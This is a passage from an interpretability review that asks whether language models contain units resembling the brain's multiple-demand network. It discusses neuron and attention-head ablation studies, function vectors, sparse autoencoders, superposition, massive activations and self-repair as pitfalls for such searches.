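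The selectivity of the formal-reasoning neurons is another reason to doubt the comparison with the MD network. Replacing their activations lowered performance on other formal tasks by 32.0 points, but on tasks in other domains by only 3.0. A domain-general set should matter for difficult problems of many kinds, so these neurons look more like specialists in formal problems. However, the physical and social questions may have been too easy to need a domain-general set. Working out how Ali feels after winning a competition, for example, takes little effort, and in people the MD network responds less to easy tasks. Settling this would require harder questions in all the domains.

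Attribution patching with minimal pairs would also miss an obvious counterpart to the multiple-demand network, neurons that respond to difficulty, when both problems in a pair are equally hard. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on both 149 + 577 + 205 and 149 + 574 + 205, but 1 on any sum of two numbers. The difference in its activation between the paired problems is zero, so its score is zero too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a similar warning in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not components that recognise a question about political leaders.

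Three of the four logic tasks have a version of this problem. In one, the model reads that proud farmers are smart, that smart farmers are bold, and that farmers are proud. The original question is which of two statements is right, and the alternative is which is wrong. Both require the same deduction, so a neuron that represents its conclusion could activate equally in both and score zero. The neurons that score highly may be those that use the word "right" or "wrong" to pick a statement.

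The method could still detect other kinds of counterpart to the MD network. In Duncan's theory, the network selects the relevant information at each step and assigns it to a role. A model neuron that did this would probably activate differently for the two problems in a pair, because the relevant information differs between them. The study's results are therefore some evidence against a small set of neurons that handles the decisive information in every domain, though they are uninformative about a general signal of effort. If such a set had large effects, the top 0.1% of neurons for different domains should overlap more than they do.

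### Neurons on every list

Han and colleagues mention "Shared" neurons only in the caption to a figure that plots where the selected neurons lie in the network. They count a neuron as shared if it was selected for at least two of the four domains. They did not ablate these neurons as a group or examine how many were selected for three or four domains, so the most obvious candidates for domain-general units remain untested.

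Overlaps between pairs of tasks do not show whether any neurons are shared by all the tasks. If each pair among tasks A, B and C shares 80 neurons, all three tasks could share the same 80, or there could be no neuron that all three share. The second case would be like Thomson's explanation of human test scores. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to count the neurons that all the tasks share.

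Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, did this for seven tasks: three sets of legal questions, mathematics word problems, medical questions, questions about everyday physical situations, and translation. They studied seven models and counted values inside both the attention mechanism and the feed-forward part as "neurons".

They also scored neurons differently, by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the probability of the right answer. This estimates how far that probability would fall if the activation were zero. The score doesn't involve a comparison with a second problem, so neuron C in the earlier example, with an activation of 6.0 and a gradient of 0.5, would score 3.0 instead of zero. The method can therefore detect a neuron that is equally active on every hard problem, but it will also pick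 out neurons that the model needs for processing any prompt.

For each task, the researchers took the top 0.5% of neurons.

| Model | Neurons on each list | Neurons on all seven lists | Share of each list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 37% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 20% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 6% |
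| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% |

Seven unrelated lists of neurons would almost certainly have none in common, so six of the models have a real set of shared neurons. In four of them (Llama, Olmo and the two Qwen models), setting one task's top neurons to zero often ruined performance on other tasks too. When the researchers kept the shared neurons and removed only the rest of the list, the damage was mainly to the task they had used to choose the neurons. In Llama, the damage may have been narrower partly because they removed 37% fewer neurons. In the Qwen models, they removed only 6% fewer and still saw a similar change, which suggests that removing the shared neurons causes much of the wider damage.

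These neurons matter for many different tasks, but a counterpart to the MD network should have other properties too. Onami and colleagues did not compare easy problems with hard ones, or remove only the shared neurons to see whether the model could still write fluent text. Translation is also one of the seven tasks, so a neuron on every list is important for both translating a sentence and solving a mathematics problem, which suggests the shared neurons do something more basic than reasoning.

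### Reasoning or answer format?

The accuracy scores are a stronger reason to doubt that the shared neurons do the reasoning. Each question about physical situations has two options, so a model that had lost only its ability to reason should still get about half right by guessing. When Onami and colleagues removed Qwen3-8B's top neurons for this task, its accuracy fell from 78.8% to zero. The damaged model had probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring could recognise.

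Some of the intact models seem to have had the same trouble. GPT-OSS-20B scored only 11.2% on the two-option questions before any ablation, and 38.9% after random neurons were removed. Removing random neurons from Qwen3-8B raised its score on one set of legal questions from 14.2% to 43.6%. It is hard to attribute such jumps to better reasoning. They also make the absence of shared neurons in GPT-OSS-20B hard to interpret, because the model did badly on most of the tasks even before ablation.

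Format is less of a problem in the study by Han and colleagues, because both problems in a pair have the same format, so a neuron that responds only to format will score zero. But a neuron that helps select an answer in a particular format could still score highly. In seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social tasks, the model gets two solved examples, each ending in a label such as "floats" or "sinks", and has to label a third. A neuron that copies the appropriate label from the examples could serve all 10 tasks without doing any physical or social reasoning. This might help explain why physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains (4.7%), although some social questions may also require knowledge of the physical world.

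*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell from a model's activations which type of reasoning a question required, with 100% accuracy. When the researchers removed the influence of the question's source, the number of options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance. This test may have been too strict, because if each type of reasoning came from its own source, removing the influence of the source would also remove any real difference between the types. Even so, the original accuracy is not evidence of separate kinds of reasoning, since the classifier could have relied on format.

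A shared format cannot explain all the overlap in neurons between tasks, at least in arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that a small set of neurons handled the same calculations whether they were written as symbols, word problems or code. The models could do the calculations with only these neurons working, and failed without them. When a model got a problem wrong in one format, replacing these neurons' activations with those from another format usually corrected the answer, while doing the same with random neurons made almost no difference. These results support the idea that the overlap among arithmetic tasks reflects a shared calculation, but they do not extend to other domains.

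Models may also share information across formats without sharing individual neurons. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) expressed 18 concepts in six forms, including English prose, Python code and mathematical notation, and compared the activations of five models. In the middle layers, they found a set of 10 directions that carried information about the concept and almost none about the form. They also found that prose and mathematics were more similar to each other than either was to code, whereas Han and colleagues found that mathematics and code share more neurons with each other than either does with other kinds of reasoning. These results need not conflict, because Yuan and Su compared how models represent a concept, while Han and colleagues compared which neurons affect an answer. But mathematics may not group with code on every measure of similarity.

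To separate reasoning from format, researchers would have to vary the two independently. They could give a model the same easy and hard sums as open-ended, four-option and yes-or-no questions, then do the same with physical and social problems. They could also add trivial tasks in each format, such as repeating the second of four options. Neurons that matter for every multiple-choice task, including the trivial ones, probably handle the format. A better candidate for a counterpart to the MD network would be a set of neurons that matters for hard problems in every domain and format but not for repeating an option.

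## Which transformer components are known to serve many tasks?

Interpretability researchers study how trained models compute their answers. Without using the brain as a guide, they have found several components that matter for many tasks. Most are attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In these studies, researchers treat a head's whole output vector as the unit, rather than a single neuron or residual-stream value. A model has far fewer heads than neurons (Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads), so researchers can test heads one at a time.

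### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where such heads promote "sat" as the next word. They rely on another head in an earlier layer:

1. At "sat", the earlier head copies in information about the previous token, so the stream there now records that "cat" came just before.
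2. At the second "cat", the induction head gives most weight to the position that records a preceding "cat", which is "sat".
3. The induction head copies information about "sat" into the stream at the second "cat", which raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

This works whatever the tokens are, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by running models on random sequences that repeat.

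"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. The paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this measure jumped early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. One-layer models normally form no induction heads and showed no jump, but both appeared when the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could use the previous token. Removing induction heads from small models without feed-forward parts eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for the largest models was only correlational.

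In-context learning can also mean working out a task from a few examples in the prompt, and induction heads matter much less for this. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed induction heads from 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, but kept any that were among the 2% of heads that contribute most to representing the task. In models above a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports a similar result from training. Models trained without a signal from tokens an induction head could predict developed fewer and weaker induction heads, but still learned tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt.

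Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found induction heads that copy whole words by meaning and also take part in word-by-word translation. Removing the heads that copy single tokens made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

### Function-vector heads

Suppose a prompt contains "hot: cold, big: small, clean:". To answer "dirty", a model must first infer that the task is to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched for heads that carry the result of this inference. They recorded each head's average output at the end of such prompts, then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer showed a consistent task. Finally, they put one head's average output back and measured

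effect = *P*(right answer, with the head's output restored) − *P*(right answer, without it)

If restoring a head raises the probability of "dirty" from 5% to 20%, for instance, its effect is 0.15.

The researchers took the 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads with the largest effects averaged over many tasks, and summed these heads' average outputs on one task to get that task's function vector. Adding the vector to the residual stream raised the model's average accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and French translation. On 34 other tasks, average accuracy with the vector was 46.1%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when it had examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences about looking up a word in a dictionary. The same vector works for "clean" and "hot", so it does not contain the answer, and later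 parts of the model must still find the opposite.

Yin and Steinhardt provide the best evidence that function-vector heads serve many tasks. They chose the heads using 26 tasks and removed them while the models did 19 others. Accuracy fell substantially, and the gap between this drop and the drop from removing induction heads grew with model size. However, all 19 were language tasks, and many would be easy for people. The heads' training history suggests a link with copying, since many of them first behaved like induction heads and changed later, while no head changed in the other direction.

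Which heads rank highest for a task depends partly on how the task is presented. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that give examples with prompts that give written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Of the top 20 heads for each method, only seven were shared in models with 3 billion parameters, and four in models with 8 billion. Two random lists of 20 from 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average, so the overlap is greater than chance, but most of the heads differ.

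The same heads can produce different output for the same task when the question format changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and cause and effect, from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, vectors from the two formats pointed in almost unrelated directions. Adding the multiple-choice vector for opposites to an open-ended prompt ending in "salty" raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points, because the multiple-choice answers had begun with one. Adding the open-ended vector instead raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points. The heads that represented each relation consistently across formats were largely separate from those that most influenced the answers, and adding their output changed the answers less.

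Heads sensitive to the task can also work against the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small models four examples of a rule, such as "answer A if the two numbers add up to more than 7". Removing the heads that opposed the right answer raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points. In one model, removing the supporting heads and removing the opposing heads had similar but opposite effects, and removing both left the average preference for the right answer almost unchanged. Ablating a whole set of units can therefore make the set look unimportant even when its members have large effects. The heads' roles also depended on the task, as one group opposed the right answer on a number rule but supported it when the task was to give opposites. Stronger models might behave differently, because the model in which the effects cancelled was right only 54.6%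 of the time on questions with two possible answers.

### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads fetch particular facts from a long text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified these heads by hiding a sentence in thousands of words of unrelated text and asking the model about it. One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. A head scored a point each time the model wrote a word from the hidden sentence while the head gave that word its greatest attention weight. Only about 3% to 6% of heads did this for at least a tenth of the words.

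Removing the 50 strongest retrieval heads cut scores on this test below 50 out of 100 in every model, while removing random heads did much less harm. One model without its retrieval heads wrote a fluent recommendation to go to the beach.

Retrieval heads also matter for written reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on general knowledge, questions that require combining several facts, and school mathematics. Removing these heads had little effect when the model gave only an answer, but significantly reduced performance when it wrote out its reasoning first. Written reasoning requires a model to look back at the question and its own earlier steps, and without retrieval heads Mistral-7B missed important information in the prompt.

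Later work found that many more heads take part. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, identified the heads doing the copying separately for each new token. Llama-3.1-8B used about 13 at a time, but 238 of its 1,024 heads took part at some point. Removing the heads in use at each moment hurt performance more than removing the same number from a fixed list of the strongest ones. This difference is partly a result of the method, because Lin and colleagues let the model produce a token and then removed the heads that had attended to it. Still, a fixed list of the top 20 leaves out many heads that sometimes retrieve information.

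The original score also counts only exact copying, so it may miss heads that retrieve information by meaning, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. That study instead chose heads by how much weight they give to text relevant to a question. According to *DySCO* (2026), heads chosen this way generalise well across search tasks on different subjects and across several kinds of reasoning about long texts.

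### How often do circuits reuse the same heads?

If a model uses general-purpose components, the same attention heads should appear in its circuits for different tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it must supply "Matthew". In the other, it reads about several coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads across the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both, four were only in the name circuit and three were only in the colour circuit.

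The shared heads mostly detect a repeated word and copy a word from earlier in the text. The main difference between the two tasks is how the model chooses which word to copy. For names, some heads suppress the name that has already appeared twice, leaving the other name. For colours, a different set of heads gathers information about which object the question mentions.

The selection heads can serve both tasks, but the unaltered GPT-2 Medium did not use them effectively for the colour questions and answered only 49.6% correctly. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to suppress the wrong colours, as they suppress the wrong name in the other task, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

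An overlap of 78% is unusually high. Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit for names has essentially no overlap with one found earlier in GPT-2 Small for choosing a later year. Hanna and colleagues report much lower figures, partly because they count connections instead of heads, and two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently.

Newer studies also find partial reuse. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that attention heads selected using symbolic problems also influenced answers to problems in ordinary language. Both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might help produce the answer without contributing to the reasoning. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) labelled heads by how well a classifier could recognise eight functions from their outputs, and 18% of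 the labelled heads in one model had more than one function. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025), a related study of text models, found that heads linked to reasoning, inference and decisions had similar profiles. Heads linked to mathematical calculation formed a separate group in Llama and Qwen models but lay next to the reasoning heads in Yi.

### Features for checking and backtracking

Researchers have also looked for directions in the residual stream that correspond to reasoning behaviours, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation vector *x* from a large dictionary of directions *d*ᵢ:

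*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *b* is a constant vector, and training pushes most of the amounts *z*ᵢ to zero. Each direction with its amount is called a feature. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses this method to look for a direction for each basic reasoning behaviour. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) adds the direction for a chosen strategy to the stream repeatedly while the model writes.

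If adding a feature makes a model write "Wait, let me check that", the feature influences the text, but the model may not have checked anything. Researchers could test this better by planting an error in the reasoning and measuring whether strengthening the feature helps the model find the error, and whether removing the feature makes the model miss it. They could also insert "wait" into a recipe or a train timetable. If the feature becomes just as active there, it probably responds to the word rather than to checking.

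*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) used features to predict whether a step in a school mathematics problem was correct. The predictions were at least 10% more accurate than always guessing the more common answer. The features therefore contain information about correctness, but the model may not use that information.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) compared how well a model's activations and the words it wrote could identify the technique used in a written solution, such as proof by induction, when the solution never named it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the activations scored 0.67 to 0.75 and the words alone scored 0.70 to 0.73. These vectors represent mathematical ideas rather than behaviours such as checking, but the comparison suggests that activations can appear to show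 how a model is reasoning when the vocabulary of its text shows just as much. Neither result shows that a feature drives correct reasoning, or that the same feature does so outside mathematics.

### How the components fare on the four tests

The following table compares these components with the requirements for a domain-general unit.

| Component | Responds more to hard versions of unlike tasks | Removal harms those tasks | Harm is greater on hard problems | Fluency and easy problems survive |
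|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Not shown | Little harm to tasks learned from examples in larger models | Not shown | Partly: models without token-copying heads can still paraphrase |
| Function-vector heads | Not shown | Yes, across 19 language tasks | Not shown | Doubtful: simple tasks suffer when the model must infer them from examples |
| Retrieval heads | Not shown | Yes, when the answer depends on earlier text | Only indirectly: written reasoning suffers more than direct answers | Mostly: text stays fluent and direct answers change little |
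| Heads shared by the name and colour circuits | Not shown | Yes, but the two tasks are similar | Not shown | Not shown |
| Features for reasoning behaviours | Not shown | Not shown across domains | Not shown | Not shown |

Most of the gaps arise because researchers chose different kinds of task, such as opposites and capital cities, without making an easy and a hard version of each. The result for retrieval heads comes closest to the third test, but written reasoning and direct answers differ both in how much work the model does and in how often it must look back at earlier text. An easy question about a long document might depend on these heads more than a hard question the model can answer from memory.

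### Do function-vector heads control a task?

A component can serve many tasks without resembling the MD network. Copying is useful in almost every task, but something has to determine what to copy and what to do with it. If Anna's box holds a key and Ben's holds a coin, a retrieval head can fetch "coin" only after the model has identified Ben's box as the relevant one. In Duncan's account, the MD network selects the relevant information and assembles the steps of a task.

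Function-vector heads come closest to serving many tasks because their output determines which operation the rest of the model carries out. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Gemma 2-2B with abstract patterns. In the pattern ABA, the third word repeats the first, so "lamp, river" should be followed by "lamp". Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time. Adding the function vector for ABA raised accuracy to 86%, while adding random vectors of the same size resulted in 0.5%.

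The researchers then removed nine heads that turn an abstract role, such as A, back into the word that fills it. They call these retrieval heads, but they are different from the retrieval heads that copy facts from long texts. Accuracy with the function vector fell to 13%. The vector still supplied the rule, but the model could no longer apply it. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) had proposed that these heads are the last stage of a circuit that first converts words into roles and then predicts the next role. Transformers trained from scratch on a similar task also develop heads for the first stage, according to *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). These findings support the idea that some heads signal the rule and others apply it.

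One argument against this is that the signal is brief and covers very little. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 3 models, mainly by copying the whole residual stream at one token. This method is closely related to function vectors, which gave similar results. A classifier could identify the task from almost any point after the first example, but in most tasks only the vector from the token just before the answer could make the model do the task in another prompt. For two counting tasks, even that vector recovered less than half the accuracy the model had with 32 examples.

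When a prompt required different tasks in a row, such as giving an opposite and then a capital city, the function vector usually produced only the first answer. Signals for the later tasks appeared at the commas before their answers, but copying those signals alone did not fully restore the model's ability to do those tasks. This is partly compatible with Duncan's theory, since a system that works step by step might well represent each step only when it is needed. But such a system would also have to track results and choose the next step, and these experiments do not show function-vector heads doing either.

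Models also seem to have several ways of setting a task. They use mostly different heads for instructions and for examples. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports another set of heads in models that learn from examples to add one to every sum, so that 3 + 3 becomes 7. Together, these heads write the instruction "add one" into the residual stream. None of them are on the function-vector list, although their role seems similar. In people, by contrast, the same MD regions respond to many different kinds of demand.

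The tasks are a further limit because giving an opposite takes one operation, whereas a matrix puzzle takes several. A function vector could cause a model to continue a change in size, but the model would still need some way to move on to shading and to retain the result that the missing figure is large.

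## Why does distributed computation make such units hard to find?

No set of model units has yet passed all four tests for a counterpart to the MD network. Models may have no such units. But if a model spreads each computation over many units that also do other work, a test can miss a general process or make specialised parts look general.

### Three features in two units

Superposition lets a model store more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction across several units. Suppose two units have to store three features: that a sum needs a carry, that a speaker is joking, and that a tower will fall. The model can space the three directions evenly around a circle:

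| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Signal left after zeroing unit 1 | Signal left after zeroing unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Joke | −0.5 | 0.87 | 75% | 25% |
| Fall | −0.5 | −0.87 | 75% | 25% |

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each unit's value by that feature's entry in the table and adding the results. When only the carry feature is present, the reading is 1 for carry and −0.5 for each of the others. A nonlinear function then sets the negative readings to zero, leaving only carry. If carry and joke occur together, each reading is only 0.5, so the arrangement works best for features that rarely occur together.

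Neither unit stands for one feature. Unit 1 changes with all three features, and zeroing it weakens all three, so a researcher running an ablation study could mistake it for a domain-general unit, even though every feature in this model belongs to a single domain. The same ambiguity affects real results. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a unit that ranked in the top 1% for 52 of 67 grammatical phenomena. It might carry something those phenomena have in common, or it might carry small shares of many unrelated features.

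Researchers can distinguish these cases by moving information between tasks. If a unit does the same job in two domains, a change in its activity measured in one should have the right effect when applied in the other. Sahin and colleagues tested attention heads this way, using a difference measured on photograph problems to shift a model's answers about beliefs. The two studies that used the MD localizer did not run this kind of test. Han and colleagues didn't either, since they always took the replacement values from the task the model was doing at the time.

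### A signal too faint to see in one unit

A general signal of difficulty could also be a direction to which thousands of units each contribute a little. In the earlier LLaMA-3-8B example, a hard problem moved the residual stream by 3.2 along such a direction, which changed each of the 4,096 values by only 0.05.

Suppose each value also varies from problem to problem for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 hard and 100 easy problems, as in the MD localizer, the expected *t*-value of a single unit is

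0.05 / √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.35

Chance alone gives 1% of unrelated units a *t*-value above 2.3, so luck would largely determine which units make the top 1%. The difference along the whole direction is 3.2 and its *t*-value is about 23, provided the unrelated variation is independent across units. A localizer could therefore return a nearly random list of units from a model with a strong general signal. Removing those units would then do no more harm than removing random ones, as Jamaa and colleagues found.

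The remedy is to look for the direction itself. Researchers can average the activations on hard problems, subtract the average on easy ones, and check whether the resulting direction also separates hard from easy problems in a domain they did not use to find it. They can then remove it from the stream *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

where *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1. Even this is not perfectly selective. In the two-unit model, removing any one feature's direction costs the other two a quarter of their signal, although directions in a model with thousands of values per layer can overlap far less.

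Several studies have used parts of this method. Lugoloobi and Russell found and altered a direction for difficulty in mathematics, and *Logical subspace in LLMs* removed directions that support logic. The searches modelled on the MD network ranked units individually, so they could not have detected a signal spread this thinly across units.

### What sparse autoencoders add

Sparse autoencoders are designed to undo superposition by rebuilding the stream from a large dictionary of features. In the two-unit example, an ideal autoencoder would recover carry, joke and fall as separate features. Researchers could then apply the four tests to features instead of units.

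Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, predicted the brain responses of eight people who listened to 200 sentences. They used Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 values, and two ready-made autoencoders with about 16,400 and 32,000 features. With the larger autoencoder, about 18 features per voxel predicted the responses nearly as well as the original 2,304 values did. Many of the chosen features had a recognisable subject, such as emotions, places or failure.

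That is good evidence that sparse features capture real structure in the model, but researchers choose the number of features, so a dictionary of 32,000 does not show that the model has 32,000 features. Their choice could determine whether a general feature appears at all. A small dictionary might contain one feature for hard problems, where a larger one has separate features for hard sums and hard syllogisms. Training can also favour general features. The larger dictionary in this study consists of five nested sets, and its training required the first set to approximate the stream by itself, which encourages broad features in that set and finer ones in the rest.

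Two of the features that often helped predict voxels reflected sentence length. They were active only on the first token, so their average over a sentence was higher for short sentences than for long ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues and Jamaa and colleagues averaged in the same way when they looked for MD units. To show that a feature tracks difficulty, researchers would therefore have to find the effect in prompts of equal length and in more than one dictionary. They would also have to check the part of the stream that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, because a general signal could remain there. The searches for MD units did not use sparse autoencoders. The studies of checking and backtracking features did, but they did not compare easy and hard problems across dissimilar domains.

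### A few enormous values

A few residual-stream values are thousands of times larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a value massive if its magnitude is over 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values they examined in one layer were massive. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. Massive values appear at the same two positions in the vector for every input, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

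These values barely change from one text to another. They cause later heads to attend to the tokens that carry them, and those heads then add nearly the same vector to the residual stream at every position, which the model uses as a constant. When Sun and colleagues set the four values to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Accuracy did not change when they instead set the values to their usual levels, or when they zeroed four values of ordinary size.

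A unit like this matters for every task, but it does not track difficulty and probably plays no part in reasoning. Removing it harms some models more than others. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many models and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

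| Model | Intact | Massive values set to zero | Massive values set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found no massive values in one 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and no reliable way to predict which models would break. The same localizer could therefore give quite different results in two models because of factors unrelated to reasoning.

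Massive values can also enter a localizer's list by accident. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averages 2,557 and the next −1,507, both on the first token. Suppose the hard sums take 18 tokens and the easy ones 12, and the other tokens have values near zero in the same units. Averaged over all tokens, the positive value is 142 for hard sums and 213 for easy ones, so it appears to fall as the sums get harder. The negative value goes from −126 for easy sums to −84 for hard ones, so it appears to rise. Because both values barely vary on the first token, these differences would look extremely reliable. The negative value would rank near the top and the positive one near the bottom, although neither had changed. This might help explain why Jamaa and colleagues did the most damage to mathematics by removing the units with the lowest *t*-values, but they did not report which list contained the massive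 values.

Random controls can also hit the units with massive values. In LLaMA2-7B, the two places hold massive values from layer 2 to layer 30, for a total of 58 of the model's 131,072 units. A random 1% of units has a 44% chance of including at least one of them. Such hits can't always be disastrous, because random ablation did little harm on average in the language experiments by AlKhamissi and colleagues. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, zeroed all the massive values together at the layer where they first appear. Still, the damage could vary a lot between random draws. AlKhamissi and colleagues used three draws per model, while Jamaa and colleagues used 15, which gives a steadier average.

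In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced these values to a single layer in several model families and found that they pass almost unchanged to later layers. Researchers cannot count on being able to train models without them. Sun and colleagues prevented them in GPT-2 by giving each attention head explicit constants to use instead, but Owen and colleagues found that this does not work in every model. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when small models were given a separate, protected channel for their answers, the huge values reappeared there.

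As controls, researchers can record activity at the last token, match prompt lengths, and hold massive values at their usual level during ablation. They have to calculate that level from tokens of the same kind. For example, if a value is 2,557 on the first token and near zero on the next 99, its overall mean is about 26, and setting it to 26 on the first token is almost the same as zeroing it. Owen and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging first tokens separately.

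Han and colleagues guarded best against this problem. They measured feed-forward neurons at the last token before the answer and used pairs of problems with the same number of tokens. Tsvilodub and colleagues also recorded activity just before the answer. Jamaa and colleagues averaged activity over all tokens and set the selected units to zero, so their results are the most exposed to the problem.

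### Later layers can hide the damage

When researchers remove part of a model, later parts often compensate for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this for whole attention layers in models recalling facts. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might be expected to produce spare capacity.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much later parts of a model compensate when a single attention head's contribution is removed. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, not counting any use later parts make of that output. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is replaced by one that contributes nothing, the score should fall by 0.5 if later parts don't compensate. If it falls by only 0.2, later parts have made up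 0.3.

Many heads in Pythia-1B showed this pattern when tested on a million tokens of ordinary text, and so did heads in other model families. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the removed head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the effect needs no backup component. A transformer divides the final stream by a number proportional to its overall size before scoring the next token. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so this step magnifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, the change in the correct token's score is

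Δ*ℓ* = (*S*/*S*′ − 1)*ℓ* + (*S*/*S*′)Δ*E*

Here *ℓ* is the original score, Δ*E* is the change in the head's direct effect, and *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after the removal. If the score is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, then the score changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the compensation. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write, and remove less when there is less to cancel.

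A small drop in accuracy does not prove that the removed units were unused, because the remaining parts of the model may compensate for their loss. Compensation also complicates the comparison of easy and hard problems. If the remaining parts can take over an easy sum but not a hard one, removing ordinary arithmetic units could reduce accuracy more on hard sums, even though the units respond equally to both.

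One control for compensation is to hold every later component at its original output while removing the chosen units, which isolates the direct effect of the removal. Another is to disable possible backups at the same time. Hanna and colleagues came close to this when they tested circuits by feeding the wrong input to every connection outside the circuit, so that nothing outside it could compensate correctly. The searches with localizers and the ablations by Han and colleagues measured only the total change in the model's answers. They removed many units together, which probably disabled some backups, but they did not test for compensation.

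### Zero is often an abnormal value

Zeroing has the opposite weakness, because the abnormal value can itself disrupt the model's computation. Suppose a residual-stream value is about 9.5 on easy problems and 10.5 on hard ones. Setting it to zero shifts it by about ten times the difference between easy and hard problems.

The form of ablation also affects rescaling. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head in a small Pythia model helped most. Zeroing the head shrank the residual stream on all of these tokens, while swapping in the head's output from unrelated text shrank it on 91% of them. For another head, zeroing could raise the correct token's score even though the head was contributing to that score.

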